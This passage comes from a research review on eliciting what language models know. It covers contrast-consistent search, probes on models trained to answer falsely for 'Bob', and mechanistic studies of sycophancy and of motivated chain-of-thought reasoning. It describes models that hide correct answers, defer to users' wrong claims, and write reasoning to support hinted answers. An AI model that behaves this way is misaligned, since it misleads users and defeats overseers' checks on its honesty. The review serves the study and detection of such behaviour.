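| The thief swaps it for a perfect fake | No | Yes | None that people can trust |

Both reporters match every available label, so training on those labels does not favour the direct translator. If people sometimes mislabel a case because the footage fooled them, training favours the human simulator, which reproduces their mistakes.

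Better labels would help only up to a point. One person could operate the vault and try to fool another who watches the footage, then label the footage with what really happened. A reporter that imitated the person watching would get some of these cases wrong. But a reporter that imitated a more thorough person, who considers every trick a human could think of, would get them right and still miss tricks no human could think of. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe any plausible case in which it fails, so their argument shows that training could produce a human simulator, but not how often it would.

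Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this argument in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They count an answer as honest if it is the most probable one given the model's beliefs. Suppose the people who check answers make no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations, and the training method doesn't favor some models that perform perfectly in training over others. Then the method may produce a model that gives whatever answer the checkers would believe. If the checkers do make mistakes in training, and a model can learn to predict those mistakes, every model that performs best in training will be dishonest in this way.

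The proof covers methods that judge a model only by its behaviour. It does not rule out methods that examine the model's internals, as probes do, or a training process that happens to favour honest models.

### Contrast-consistent search

An ordinary probe needs labels, which people can't provide when they can't check the answers. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed a probe that needs no labels. The method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" cannot both be the right answer to a question.

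1. Take a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and write it out twice, once followed by "Yes" ($x^+$) and once by "No" ($x^-$).
2. Run the model on both versions and record the hidden state of the last token in each.
3. From every "Yes" hidden state, subtract the average of all the "Yes" hidden states, and do the same for "No". Without this normalisation, the most obvious difference within each pair would be the word at the end.
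4. Train a linear probe that gives each version a probability $p$ of being true, choosing its weights to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

$$L = \big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by giving every version 0.5, so the second term, the confidence loss, penalises a pair in which neither probability is close to zero.

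Suppose the probe gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "No" a probability of 0.2. The consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01, the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, and the total is 0.05. A probe that gave both versions 0.5 would have a loss of 0.25, all from the confidence loss. To answer the question, CCS averages the probability that "Yes" is true and the probability that "No" is false. Here the average is (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85, so the answer is "Yes".

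The loss would also be 0.05 if the probabilities were swapped, with 0.2 for "Yes" and 0.9 for "No". CCS can therefore sort answers into two groups but can't determine which group contains the true answers. Burns and colleagues chose whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy on the test questions, which is a small amount of supervision. They also describe a way to identify the true group without labels, using statements joined by "and".

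They tested six models on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics, story endings and questions about short passages. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, four percentage points above the 67.2% that the models achieved when answering directly. The average excludes one model, T0, which had trained on nine of the ten datasets. The results for the other five, in percent correct, were:

| | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA |
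|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own answers | 64.3 | 76.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 |
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 |
| Probe trained with labels | 79.8 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 84.6 | 89.8 |

More than half of the average gain comes from T5 alone. A bias towards "Yes", like the one Villuri and colleagues found, can't explain the gain, because Burns and colleagues had adjusted the models' thresholds so that half of their answers fell on each side. CCS also depended less on how a question was worded, with a standard deviation across prompts of 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for the models' own answers.

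Burns and colleagues then tried to elicit wrong answers by starting each prompt with several questions that had been answered incorrectly. Most models' accuracy hardly changed, but UnifiedQA's fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. Those CCS figures come from UnifiedQA's encoder, which processes the question. In the decoder, which writes the answer, CCS's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, almost as much as that of the model's own answers. As in the experiments with false labels, the right answer was easier to recover from parts of the model further from the output.

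But the false content may not have caused the drop, because the models behaved in much the same way when Burns and colleagues put correctly answered questions at the start instead. UnifiedQA may simply have handled the long, unfamiliar prompt badly. The result shows that the encoder still contained useful information, but it is weak evidence that the model had the right answer and replaced it with a false one.

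### Truth or the most prominent feature

In the same paper, Burns and colleagues tested a simpler method than CCS. They subtracted each "No" hidden state from its "Yes" partner and found the first principal component, the direction along which these differences varied most. Sorting answers by that direction alone, without a consistency rule, gave 70.1% accuracy, about one point below CCS. The method finds whatever varies most after normalisation, so it works only if that is truth.

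*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that the consistency rule does not prevent a probe from detecting something other than truth. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, a probe can give the "Yes" version a probability of 1 and the "No" version 0 when the property holds, and do the reverse when it doesn't. The probabilities always add up to one and are always extreme, so the loss is zero, even though the probe in this example detects mentions of animals rather than truth. The proof does not establish that a linear probe can represent every such property, or that training would find such a probe.

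To see what training finds, Farquhar and colleagues added distractions to film reviews and gave them to Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. The task was to judge whether each review was positive. In one experiment, they ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the rate expected from guessing. The principal-component method mostly detected which word had been added, and many of the CCS probes did so perfectly. Whether a CCS probe detected the word depended on the random numbers its training started from.

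In a more realistic version, the prompt reported the opinion of an invented expert called Alice, and the methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the tone of the review. In another version, the prompt contained examples in which Alice gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given, while the other unsupervised methods mostly answered correctly.

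A probe trained with correct labels worked well throughout, so Chinchilla's hidden states still contained the right answer despite the distractions. The methods that used no labels had failed to identify it.

Burns argued that only a few features would behave as consistently as truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the one that represents the model's knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet, and each set of beliefs would be about as consistent as the truth. They acknowledge that their experiments don't establish that Chinchilla represents Alice's beliefs. The probes may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt.

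Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, explained why CCS favours prominent features. They trained probes on Llama-2-7B with one of the two loss terms at a time, using five datasets on which full CCS scored 87–100%. Accuracy was still 81–100% with only the confidence loss, but it dropped to 60–70% with only the consistency loss, which contains the idea behind the method.

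The confidence loss rewards extreme probabilities, which a probe can produce most easily along a direction in which the hidden states vary a lot. If the states barely vary along a direction, every probability stays near 0.5 and any pair looks consistent. Schouten and Bloem therefore measured consistency relative to how much the states vary in each direction. Their version was about as accurate as CCS and did not depend on a random starting point. This makes the search more dependable, but it could still find a consistent and prominent opinion instead of the truth.

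### "Quirky" models that err for Bob

Unlike the experiments above, those in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) used models trained to give false answers. The researchers made 96 such models by fine-tuning eight open models, with 0.4 to 12 billion parameters, on each of twelve datasets. They trained each one to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a particular kind of mistake when it contained "Bob".

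In the addition dataset, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. Given "25 + 47 = 82", the model should answer "False" for Alice and "True" for Bob. Bob also places a city in the Northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich, and decides whether one sentence contradicts another by looking for words like "not" and "never". Bob's answers are sometimes right by accident, so reversing them would not be enough to recover the truth.

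Mallen and colleagues trained probes only on prompts with Alice and tested them on prompts with Bob. They summarised the results as the share of a performance gap that a probe recovers:

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\mathrm{AUROC} - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\mathrm{floor}}}{\mathrm{AUROC}_{\mathrm{ceiling}} - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\mathrm{floor}}}$$

The floor is the AUROC, measured against the truth, of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers on Bob's prompts. It averaged 0.53, close to guessing. The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained and tested with correct answers on Alice's prompts, which averaged 0.89. The best method was logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, trained with correct labels on pairs like those in CCS. It recovered 89% of the gap between floor and ceiling, for an AUROC of about 0.85. The 89% is a share of that gap, not an accuracy, and a probe that recovered the whole gap would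 still make errors, as the probe does on Alice's prompts.

In a harder test, closer to the ELK problem, Mallen and colleagues trained the probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's, as if people could label only easy questions. The best method still reached an AUROC of 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap between the floor of 0.53 and the ceiling of 0.87. Recovery ranged from 92% for hemispheres to 40% for science exam questions, except on two datasets where it was below zero. The floor and ceiling for those two were so close together that the percentage means little.

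"Hard" meant larger numbers in arithmetic, less populous cities in geography, and higher error rates among a set of reference models in the language tasks. People can still check the answers to questions that are hard in these ways. Researchers need known answers to score a probe, so they can't test one directly on questions that nobody can answer.

Most of the missing 25% was still in the hidden states. When Mallen and colleagues trained a probe with correct answers on Bob's own prompts, its AUROC on hard questions was 0.862, close to the 0.867 on Alice's. The difficulty was finding the right direction from Alice's easy questions alone.

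### Why the middle layers work best

On Alice's prompts, the true answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe trained on them could learn to detect either one. Training likewise can't distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator. Only tests on Bob's prompts, where the two answers can differ, can show which one the probe learned.

Probes in the early layers detected little. Probes in the middle layers usually still identified the correct answer when Bob was wrong, presumably because the model had computed it by then but had not yet prepared Bob's answer. In the late layers, probes often detected the answer the model was about to give, so they repeated Bob's mistakes.

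Mallen and colleagues chose a layer without looking at Bob's prompts. They took the earliest layer where the probe's advantage over guessing, measured on Alice's questions, was at least 95% of the best layer's. If the best layer had an AUROC of 0.90, its advantage over guessing (0.50) would be 0.40, and they would pick the first layer to reach 0.88.

CCS was less prone to follow Bob, but it was also less accurate. Trained on Alice's easy questions, it recovered 54% of the gap on Bob's hard ones. When it trained on all the questions, it recovered only 15%, even though being able to train on hard questions without labels should in principle be a major advantage. In Mistral 7B, using a mixture of prompt templates instead of a uniform style reduced CCS's recovery from 67% to about zero, while the supervised method's fell only from 87% to 83%.

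### Flagging an answer without correcting it

Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect when a model's answers no longer tracked the truth, without determining the correct answers. For each question, they collected the probes' outputs at every layer. They used Alice's easy questions to establish the normal values of these outputs and how much they vary together, then measured how far each new question's outputs departed from that pattern using a standard statistic called the Mahalanobis distance.

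The detector separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of up to 0.95, depending on the type of probe, even though it had never seen an example from Bob. But its task was to flag any prompt from Bob, including those where Bob's rule gives the right answer, so this score does not measure how well it identifies individual false answers.

The detector seems to have responded at least partly to a change in how the model processed the question, not just to the name. Its scores were clearly lower on the three datasets where Bob's and Alice's answers differed least, even though the name was present there too.

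### How far the analogy holds

These experiments provide good evidence that the right answer was decodable, but weaker evidence that the models used it. To test whether they did, Mallen and colleagues reflected hidden states across a probe's dividing line and measured how this changed the answers to Bob's prompts. Directions calculated as the difference between the average "true" and average "false" hidden state changed the output much more than those from logistic regression. Even these had a fairly small effect in the middle layers, where the probes were best at recovering the truth.

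In six of the twelve datasets, Bob's rule depends on the truth. One of them asks who wrote a book, and Bob accepts any author whose first name is right, which a model can hardly check without knowing the real author. The other five are arithmetic. Bob accepts only sums whose first digit is one too high, so a model probably has to work out the real sum first, as Gemma did when it learned from examples that 3 + 3 should be 7. A probe that finds the real sum may therefore have found an intermediate step rather than a belief the model conceals.

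This can't account for the whole result, because a model can follow Bob's rules in the remaining six datasets without knowing the truth. For example, it does not need a city's latitude to check whether the city is east of Greenwich. Yet in the Alice-to-Bob test on questions of all difficulties, the best method recovered 91% of the gap for hemispheres, 92% for the tone of reviews, 98% for contradictions, and between 71% and 94% for the five kinds of arithmetic. The models were apparently working out correct answers even when Bob's rules did not require them.

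The training may have encouraged the models to retain the truth. Each model learned to answer the same kinds of question correctly for Alice and wrongly for Bob, so it had to keep its ability to find the right answer, and the name was a clear cue for when to give a different one. Ordinary training doesn't separate correct and incorrect answers this way. If people consistently mistake a certain kind of error for the right answer, they will reward it wherever it comes up. A model could then lose the ability to find the right answer, or never acquire it, and a probe would have nothing to recover.

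Mallen and colleagues describe another possibility that their design does not cover. A model might always use a process that gives true answers to questions people can check and false answers to questions they can't. A probe trained on the checkable questions could then learn to detect the output of that process rather than the truth, and no change of name would reveal the problem. This is the human simulator again, the case that ELK is mainly about.

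The type of fine-tuning made a modest difference. Most of the experiments used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small number of additional ones. When Mallen and colleagues retrained all the weights, the best method's average recovery on Bob's hard questions, excluding the largest model, fell from 76% to 69%. Heavier training might erase more, but one comparison between two methods is not enough to show how much.

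### Later tests on ordinary models

Some later results are encouraging. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that in more capable models, the direction separating true from false affirmative sentences is closer to the direction for statements in general. If that holds, probes trained on simple statements should generalize better in stronger models. *Unsupervised Elicitation* (2025), by Wen, Ankner and colleagues including Burns, returned to the idea of finding truth through consistency. Its algorithm uses the model's own predictions instead of its hidden states, and searches for a logically consistent set of labels in which the model can predict each label from the others. Training on these labels was competitive with training on human labels for common misconceptions and for checking solutions to school maths problems.

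In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that such benchmarks are too easy, because truth is usually the most prominent feature, true and false items are equally common, and the model can answer every question. They built datasets without these advantages and tested several methods on the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. The methods included CCS, principal components, prompting, and a probe trained on labelled examples of simple number comparisons in the hope that it would carry over to harder tasks. No method performed reliably well.

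In one test, the methods had to distinguish malicious from harmless computer commands after training on a set that was at least 99% harmless. The probe trained on number comparisons had an AUROC of 0.87 in the larger model, where no other method exceeded 0.75. In the smaller model, the same probe reached only 0.67, though CCS could reach 0.75 when trained on a balanced set. In another test, Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political opinions that are neither true nor false, and the methods' confidence was about as high for the opinions as for the maths.

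Canavan and colleagues also tried to repair the methods by combining many probes and by adding labelled easy questions to the CCS training, but this only partly helped. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) had proposed sorting the pairs into clusters and normalising each cluster separately so that a distracting feature cancels out. Canavan and colleagues tried this on a smaller scale and did not find that it changed their conclusions. They worry more that such failures would go unnoticed in real use, because people would turn to these methods when they have no correct answers to check against.

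As in the experiments with Alice, other people's views were among the most damaging distractions. On prompts about whether politicians' statements were factually correct, nearly every method's answers matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. On the maths problems, Canavan and colleagues marked one of two solutions at random with an irrelevant feature. A change of tense lowered most methods' accuracy by less than two percentage points, and extra punctuation lowered it by less than five. A remark that someone agreed with the solution lowered it by more than ten.

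## A user states a wrong answer: is the right one overridden or never formed?

The probes in the previous section recovered right answers from models that researchers had trained to give wrong ones. A single sentence from a user can also make an ordinary model give a wrong answer. If the prompt includes the user's mistaken answer, the model often repeats it, even on questions it answers correctly when the user expresses no view. Researchers call this sycophancy. The model appears to have the right answer and agree with the user anyway. When it answers without written reasoning, the main way to check this is to examine its hidden states.

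Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, tested seven open models of about seven billion parameters on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects. The models had to reply with a single letter. In one condition, a line such as "I believe the right answer is B" came before the question and always named a randomly chosen wrong option. The models chose the user's option 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. This rate overstates how many right answers the opinion displaced, because it includes questions the models would have got wrong anyway, and guessing alone would match the user 25% of the time.

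Users' claims of expertise made little difference to how often models agreed with them. Wang and colleagues had the user claim to be a beginner, intermediate or advanced in a subject, and six of the seven models agreed slightly more with beginners than with advanced users. They report an effect of no more than 4.4 percentage points for any model, but in their full results Pythia's agreement rises by 7.2 points, from 51.3% for beginners to 58.5% for advanced users. Changing "I believe" to "they believe" had a larger effect, lowering agreement by 13.6 points on average.

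### The Decision Score

To find where the user's answer takes over, Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens at each layer and read off the logits of the four letters. They then rescaled each logit by the range of all four:

$$\mathrm{DS}(x) = \frac{l_x - l_{\mathrm{low}}}{l_{\mathrm{high}} - l_{\mathrm{low}} + \epsilon}$$

Here $l_x$ is the logit of option $x$, $l_{\mathrm{low}}$ and $l_{\mathrm{high}}$ are the lowest and highest of the four logits, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose a layer gives A, B, C and D logits of 2, 5, 3 and 1, the right answer is C and the user has suggested B. The range is 5 − 1 = 4, so the scores are (2 − 1)/4 = 0.25 for A, (5 − 1)/4 = 1 for B, (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5 for C and 0 for D.

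The top option always scores 1 and the bottom one 0, however small the difference between them. Dividing all four logits by 100 would leave every score the same, although B's probability among the four letters would drop from 83% to about 25%. The score shows the order and relative spacing of the options, but not how much probability the model gives each one.

In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the right and wrong answers had similar scores through layer 10, with or without the user's opinion. The scores separated between layers 16 and 19, with the right answer scoring higher unless the prompt included the user's opinion, in which case the user's answer did. Wang and colleagues place the turning point toward the user's answer at about layer 19 in Llama and about layer 22 in Qwen2.5 7B.

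Wang and colleagues also compared the lens's full output distributions for the two prompts using KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. In Llama, it stayed close to zero until around layer 23, then rose sharply. They infer that the model's preference shifts first and a deeper change in its representations follows.

The delay could also come from the measures themselves. In the example above, suppose the user's opinion had swapped the logits of B and C. Their Decision Scores would swap too, and the KL divergence over the four letters would be 1.44. With logits a hundredth of the size, the Decision Scores would change by the same amount, but the divergence would be only about 0.0001. A single preference that starts small and grows from layer to layer would therefore show up in the Decision Score well before it showed up in the KL divergence.

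To test for causation, Wang and colleagues used activation patching. Copying Llama's hidden state from the plain prompt into the run with the opinion reduced agreement with the user by 36%. The reverse swap raised agreement on the plain prompt to 47%. But they patched Llama at layer 32, its last, and Qwen at layer 27 of 28. Replacing the hidden state that late was almost bound to change the answer. The experiment confirms that the opinion's effect reaches the end of the model, but it does not test whether anything decisive happens at layer 19 or 23.

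### A preference that never forms

Wang and colleagues observe that under pressure the model "never establishes a strong preference for the correct answer". Their curves therefore don't fit well with their conclusion that the user's opinion overrides learned knowledge in the deeper layers.

If a model forms the right answer and then suppresses it, that answer's score should rise and then fall across layers. Halawi and colleagues found roughly this pattern when they gave models false examples, and stopping GPT-J at a middle layer recovered some of its lost accuracy. When a user pressures Llama, the right answer's score stays low while the score of the user's answer rises. The lens would not have given a clearly better answer at any earlier layer.

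In that case, "overridden" describes only a difference between prompts. The model would have preferred the right answer if the user had said nothing, but the user's opinion prevented that preference from developing. The model is like a doctor who hears a colleague's wrong diagnosis before examining the patient and never considers another. That doctor might have got it right alone, but did not abandon a right answer, unlike a doctor who reaches the right diagnosis and drops it when a colleague disagrees.

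The observation is an average over many questions, so it could hide some on which the right answer led for a few layers. The lens can also miss a right answer that a probe might find in a different form or at an earlier token. The most important limit is that the user's opinion came before the question, so the model processed the question and all four options with that opinion already in its context.

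### When the wrong answer comes second

In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) gave three models with eight or nine billion parameters questions from the US medical licensing exam, each followed by a hint that a particular person thinks the answer is, say, B. The person ranged from a first-year medical student to a board-certified physician. On questions the models had answered correctly without a hint, a wrong hint from the physician cut accuracy to 15% in Llama, 29% in Qwen and 34% in Gemma. The same hint from the first-year student had almost no effect.

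This contradicts the finding that expertise hardly matters. Joswin and colleagues suggest that the earlier study described levels of competence instead of recognised ranks, sometimes in fields unrelated to the question, and that models may discount what users say about themselves. The position of the claim may also matter. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) found that moving a wrong claim, unchanged, from before the question to after it raised agreement by 2.6 to 9.9 points in all five models tested.

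When the hint comes second, Gemma seems more like it forms an answer and then replaces it. Under the lens, its probabilities stayed close to those without a hint until layer 28, where the probability of the physician's answer rose sharply and that of the right answer collapsed. Joswin and colleagues also trained probes on prompts without a hint to predict the right letter, then applied them to prompts with one. On questions where the physician changed Gemma's answer, the probes' accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5% after layer 28. Accuracy stayed almost perfect on questions where the hint didn't change the answer.

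The probes used by Joswin and colleagues can't establish their conclusion that the model erases the right answer. An accuracy of 5% is far below the 25% expected from guessing, so the probes were detecting some other letter, presumably the hinted one. On these questions, the right letter was also the one the model would have given without a hint. The probes may have learned to detect the upcoming answer, as late-layer probes did in the models trained to err for Bob. If so, they would detect the hinted letter when the model was about to give it, whether or not a trace of the right one remained.

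The hint also cannot have erased anything from the question's hidden states, because they are identical whether or not a hint follows. Anything the model had computed there was still available when it answered.

Joswin and colleagues also took the difference between the last token's hidden state at the critical layer with and without the physician's hint, and added it to the state without the hint. This switched 63–82% of the answers to the hinted letter. Adding the difference amounts to patching in the hinted state, so the last token carried most of the decision by that layer. Adding the average difference over all questions instead switched at most 7%, no more than a random direction did. They take this as evidence against a general "trust more" signal. But the hinted letter varies from question to question, so the pushes towards A, B, C and D would largely cancel when averaged, whether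 or not such a signal exists.

### Attention heads that resist or give way

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* argues that models register a user's error even when they agree with it. It ranked attention heads twice, first by how differently they respond to true and false statements, then by how differently they respond to users with right and wrong opinions. Across twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, a median of 67% of the top heads appeared on both lists. Zeroing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised agreement with wrong users from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on plain factual statements barely changed (69% to 70%).

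These heads evidently help the model resist. But the rise in agreement from 28% to 81% comes from prompts on which the model had been disagreeing with the user. This is good evidence that the model uses an error signal when it disagrees, but much weaker evidence that the signal was present in the 28% of cases where it agreed, which are the cases the paper's title describes. The check that knowledge survives is also uneven. In Qwen3-8B, factual accuracy on true-or-false statements was 50% before and after, the same as guessing would give.

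Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, looked for the attention heads involved when a model gives way to a user's challenge. They asked two small models questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and replied to each answer with a challenge like "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" Probes on the residual stream of one model, Gemma, distinguished conversations in which it abandoned a right answer from ones in which it didn't, with up to 99.6% accuracy. Part of that accuracy may come from wording, since when the model gave way, its reply often began with an apology. Only a few attention heads, in the middle layers, gave high accuracy when probed.

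They then steered the models away from the sycophantic direction in each type of component. The table shows the percentage of correct first answers that the models abandoned.

| | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 40.7 | 51.7 |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7 | 37.5 |
| Random direction in attention heads | 45.1 | 42.7 |
| Probe direction in MLPs | 43.9 | 44.4 |
| Probe direction in residual stream | 41.2 | 44.2 |
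| Probe direction in attention heads | 34.4 | 25.0 |

The residual-stream probe was an almost perfect detector, but steering along its direction had no effect on Gemma. Steering the attention heads worked better, perhaps because they move information between tokens. The heads most associated with giving way attended mostly to the user's objection and the model's own apology. The improvement was smaller on other datasets. Gemma's rate of giving way fell from 52.0% to 44.4% on MMLU and only from 52.4% to 51.5% on a set of school science questions.

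These probes detect giving way, which is a different thing from the right answer. When Genadi and colleagues steered Gemma along a "truthful" direction from earlier research, both its first and second answers became more accurate, but it abandoned right answers about as often as before. Nor does recovery after steering show that the model had retained the answer internally. Its first reply was still in the conversation, so it could have copied the answer from there. (Pushback on models that reason in writing is a separate case.)

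### Different forms of sycophancy

A model produces much the same words whether it echoes a user's false claim or a true one, but Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, found that the hidden states differ. They used simple sums and facts that the models answered correctly on a neutral prompt, and computed one direction in the hidden states for agreement with false claims, another for agreement with true ones and a third for praising the user. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the two agreement directions were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 (1 means parallel and 0 means perpendicular). By layer 25, the similarity had dropped to 0.07. Steering along one direction changed the corresponding behaviour and had little effect on the other two.

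So these models represented something that separates true claims from false ones, and it affected their output. That is consistent with a model detecting the error, but the examples don't show a model agreeing under pressure, because Vennemeyer and colleagues constructed the replies. Without steering, the model almost never agreed with a false claim. The hidden state at the end of "I think 18 − 12 = 5" may also differ from the one at the end of a correct sum simply because the model has just read a mistake.

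Models differ in whether agreement with false claims and agreement with opinions share a representation. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, trained probes on conversations in which a model either gave way to pushback or held its position. Some conversations concerned false claims, and others concerned opinions with no agreed answer. The figures are AUROCs.

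| Probe trained on → tested on | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Facts → facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Facts → opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinions → opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinions → facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |

The steering directions fit this pattern. The factual and opinion directions had a cosine similarity of 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. In Llama, steering with two separate directions reduced agreement with opinions to 7%, while a single combined direction reduced it to 14% at best. A detector built on factual errors could therefore work well on both factual errors and opinions in one model, but do little better than guessing on opinions in another.

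### Where in training it arises

How often a model changes its answer depends on how hard a suggestion pushes and on how firmly the model preferred its answer to begin with. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separate the two:

$$\mathrm{gap} = \log p(\text{own answer}) - \log p(\text{suggested answer})$$

$$\mathrm{push} = \mathrm{gap}_{\text{before}} - \mathrm{gap}_{\text{after}}$$

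If a model gives the right answer a probability of 80% and a wrong option 10%, the gap between their log-probabilities is log 8, or about 2.1. A suggestion that shifts this gap by 2.5 toward the wrong option would change the model's answer. A model that starts at 98% and 1% has a gap of about 4.6, so the same shift would leave the right answer ahead by 2.1. The second model looks more resistant, although the suggestion moved both equally.

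Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of open models from five families. These included base models, which have only learned to predict text, and versions trained further on instructions and human preferences. When the suggestion came before the question, every base model already shifted towards the suggested option. Further training mostly preserved which sources influenced the model more. In 196 of 200 comparisons between two sources, such as a professor and a stranger who is usually wrong, the base model and the released model trained from it ranked the sources the same way. Further training also made the models' typical lead for their own answers two to twenty times as large.

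Some of the effect of stating an answer had little to do with deference. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" only mentions B, yet it had between half and all of the effect of a professor's statement that the answer is B.

Within a model, the push from "I think the answer is B" varied by at most a factor of two or three between loosely and firmly held answers, while the right answer's lead over B grew several-fold. So the model's original preference still counted. The user's opinion acted somewhat like an amount added to B's score, and the right answer lost when its lead was too small. This is compatible with the low curve for the right answer in Llama, and it doesn't require a separate step in which the model suppresses a finished answer.

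When the user objected to an answer in conversation with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept it. The further-trained versions dropped it more often than their base models did at every level of certainty. Even on the fifth of questions where they were most certain, they dropped 6–52% of right answers. They gave way more often when the user named an alternative, adopting it on 61–100% of questions they had got right, compared with 12–52% when the same sentence came before the question. For several models, a firm initial preference offered almost no protection, so the idea that the model weighs the user's suggestion against its own preference does not apply here. Yao and colleagues call this behaviour compliance. They attribute some of the disagreement over where sycophancy comes from to studies using one name for both compliance and the effect of a suggestion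 made before the question.

### Sycophancy as in-context updating

A model that changes its answer because a user says it is wrong may be misusing a useful ability, which is revising answers in light of new information in the prompt. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) call this in-context updating. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, they argue that models treat a user's claim as evidence and give it too much weight.

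Researchers added wrong answers to exam questions that four models from OpenAI and Anthropic could answer correctly, and varied who endorsed those answers. The models followed an expert or textbook far more often than they followed the user. They also followed a source more often when the prompt described it as having a better track record. When a user and a reliable source backed different wrong answers, the models that switched usually chose the source's answer.

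Shapira and colleagues ran another experiment that bears directly on whether models privately keep the right answer. They told the models either that the user would see the reply or that only an independent grader would, with points for factual accuracy alone in both cases. A model that agreed only to please the user should have given the grader the right answer, but the user's wrong suggestion shifted answers by similar amounts in both conditions. A separate task with points at stake checked that the models understood who would see their reply. The result counts against deliberate flattery, though training could also produce a habit of agreeing with the user regardless of who reads the reply.

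In two open models, some of the weights that support sycophantic answers also support updating from reliable sources. Shapira and colleagues identified 1,000 weights, out of billions, that supported sycophantic answers and set them to zero. In Llama 3.1 8B, the rate at which the model yielded to pushback on new questions fell from 84.7% to 48.6%, with little change in general ability. But when a reliable source supplied the right answer to a question the model had got wrong, the model also shifted less towards that answer, by 2.86 in log-odds instead of 6.14. A separate search for weights that support updating from reliable sources found 39% of the same weights in Llama and 30% in Qwen2.5 7B. For weights involved in recalling facts, the overlap was about 1%.

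If this account is right, a sycophantic answer may be the model's revised estimate, and the model may have no better one. A probe might still recover the right answer from the hidden states, because a model can give other information more weight without erasing that answer. None of these experiments tested for the right answer in the hidden states.

Shapira and colleagues trained a probe to recognise sycophantic replies, using cases where the user suggests a wrong option along with the question. On new questions with the same wording, its accuracy averaged 99.4% across the two open models, with an AUROC of 1.000. When the user instead challenged an answer the model had already given, accuracy fell to 50.8%, about the rate of guessing, but the AUROC was still 0.786. When the user offered an argument for the wrong answer, accuracy was 51.8% and the AUROC was 0.752.

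The probe still tended to score sycophantic replies higher than honest ones, but the scores had shifted relative to its cut-off, as with the model in the first section that answered "YES" to everything. Choosing a new cut-off would normally require labelled examples of the new kind of pressure, and the probe would still rank a sycophantic reply below an honest one about a quarter of the time.

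## A misleading hint: reasoning written to support an answer already chosen

A model's written reasoning may only be an argument for an answer that came from somewhere else, so it may not show how the model reached that answer, even though it seems to reveal more than a single-letter answer would. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a model that was given a trigonometry problem with the hint "the answer is 4". An analysis of its internal computations showed that the model had worked backwards from the hint, producing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that value would lead to 4.

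Researchers call this motivated or post-hoc reasoning. If the model would have given a different answer without the hint, its hidden states might still carry that answer while it argues for the hinted one. Most experiments on hints instead test whether the hidden states reveal that the hint influenced the model.

### The same question with and without a hint

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) asked models each multiple-choice question once without a hint, then once for every option with a hint pointing to that option. They sorted the hinted responses into three groups by comparing the answers. Suppose the question is which planet has the most known moons, and the model correctly chooses Saturn without a hint.

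- Motivated: the hint says Jupiter and the model switches to Jupiter, perhaps arguing that the largest planet must hold the most moons.
- Resistant: the hint says Jupiter and the model still answers Saturn.
- Aligned: the hint says Saturn and the model answers Saturn, as it would have done anyway.

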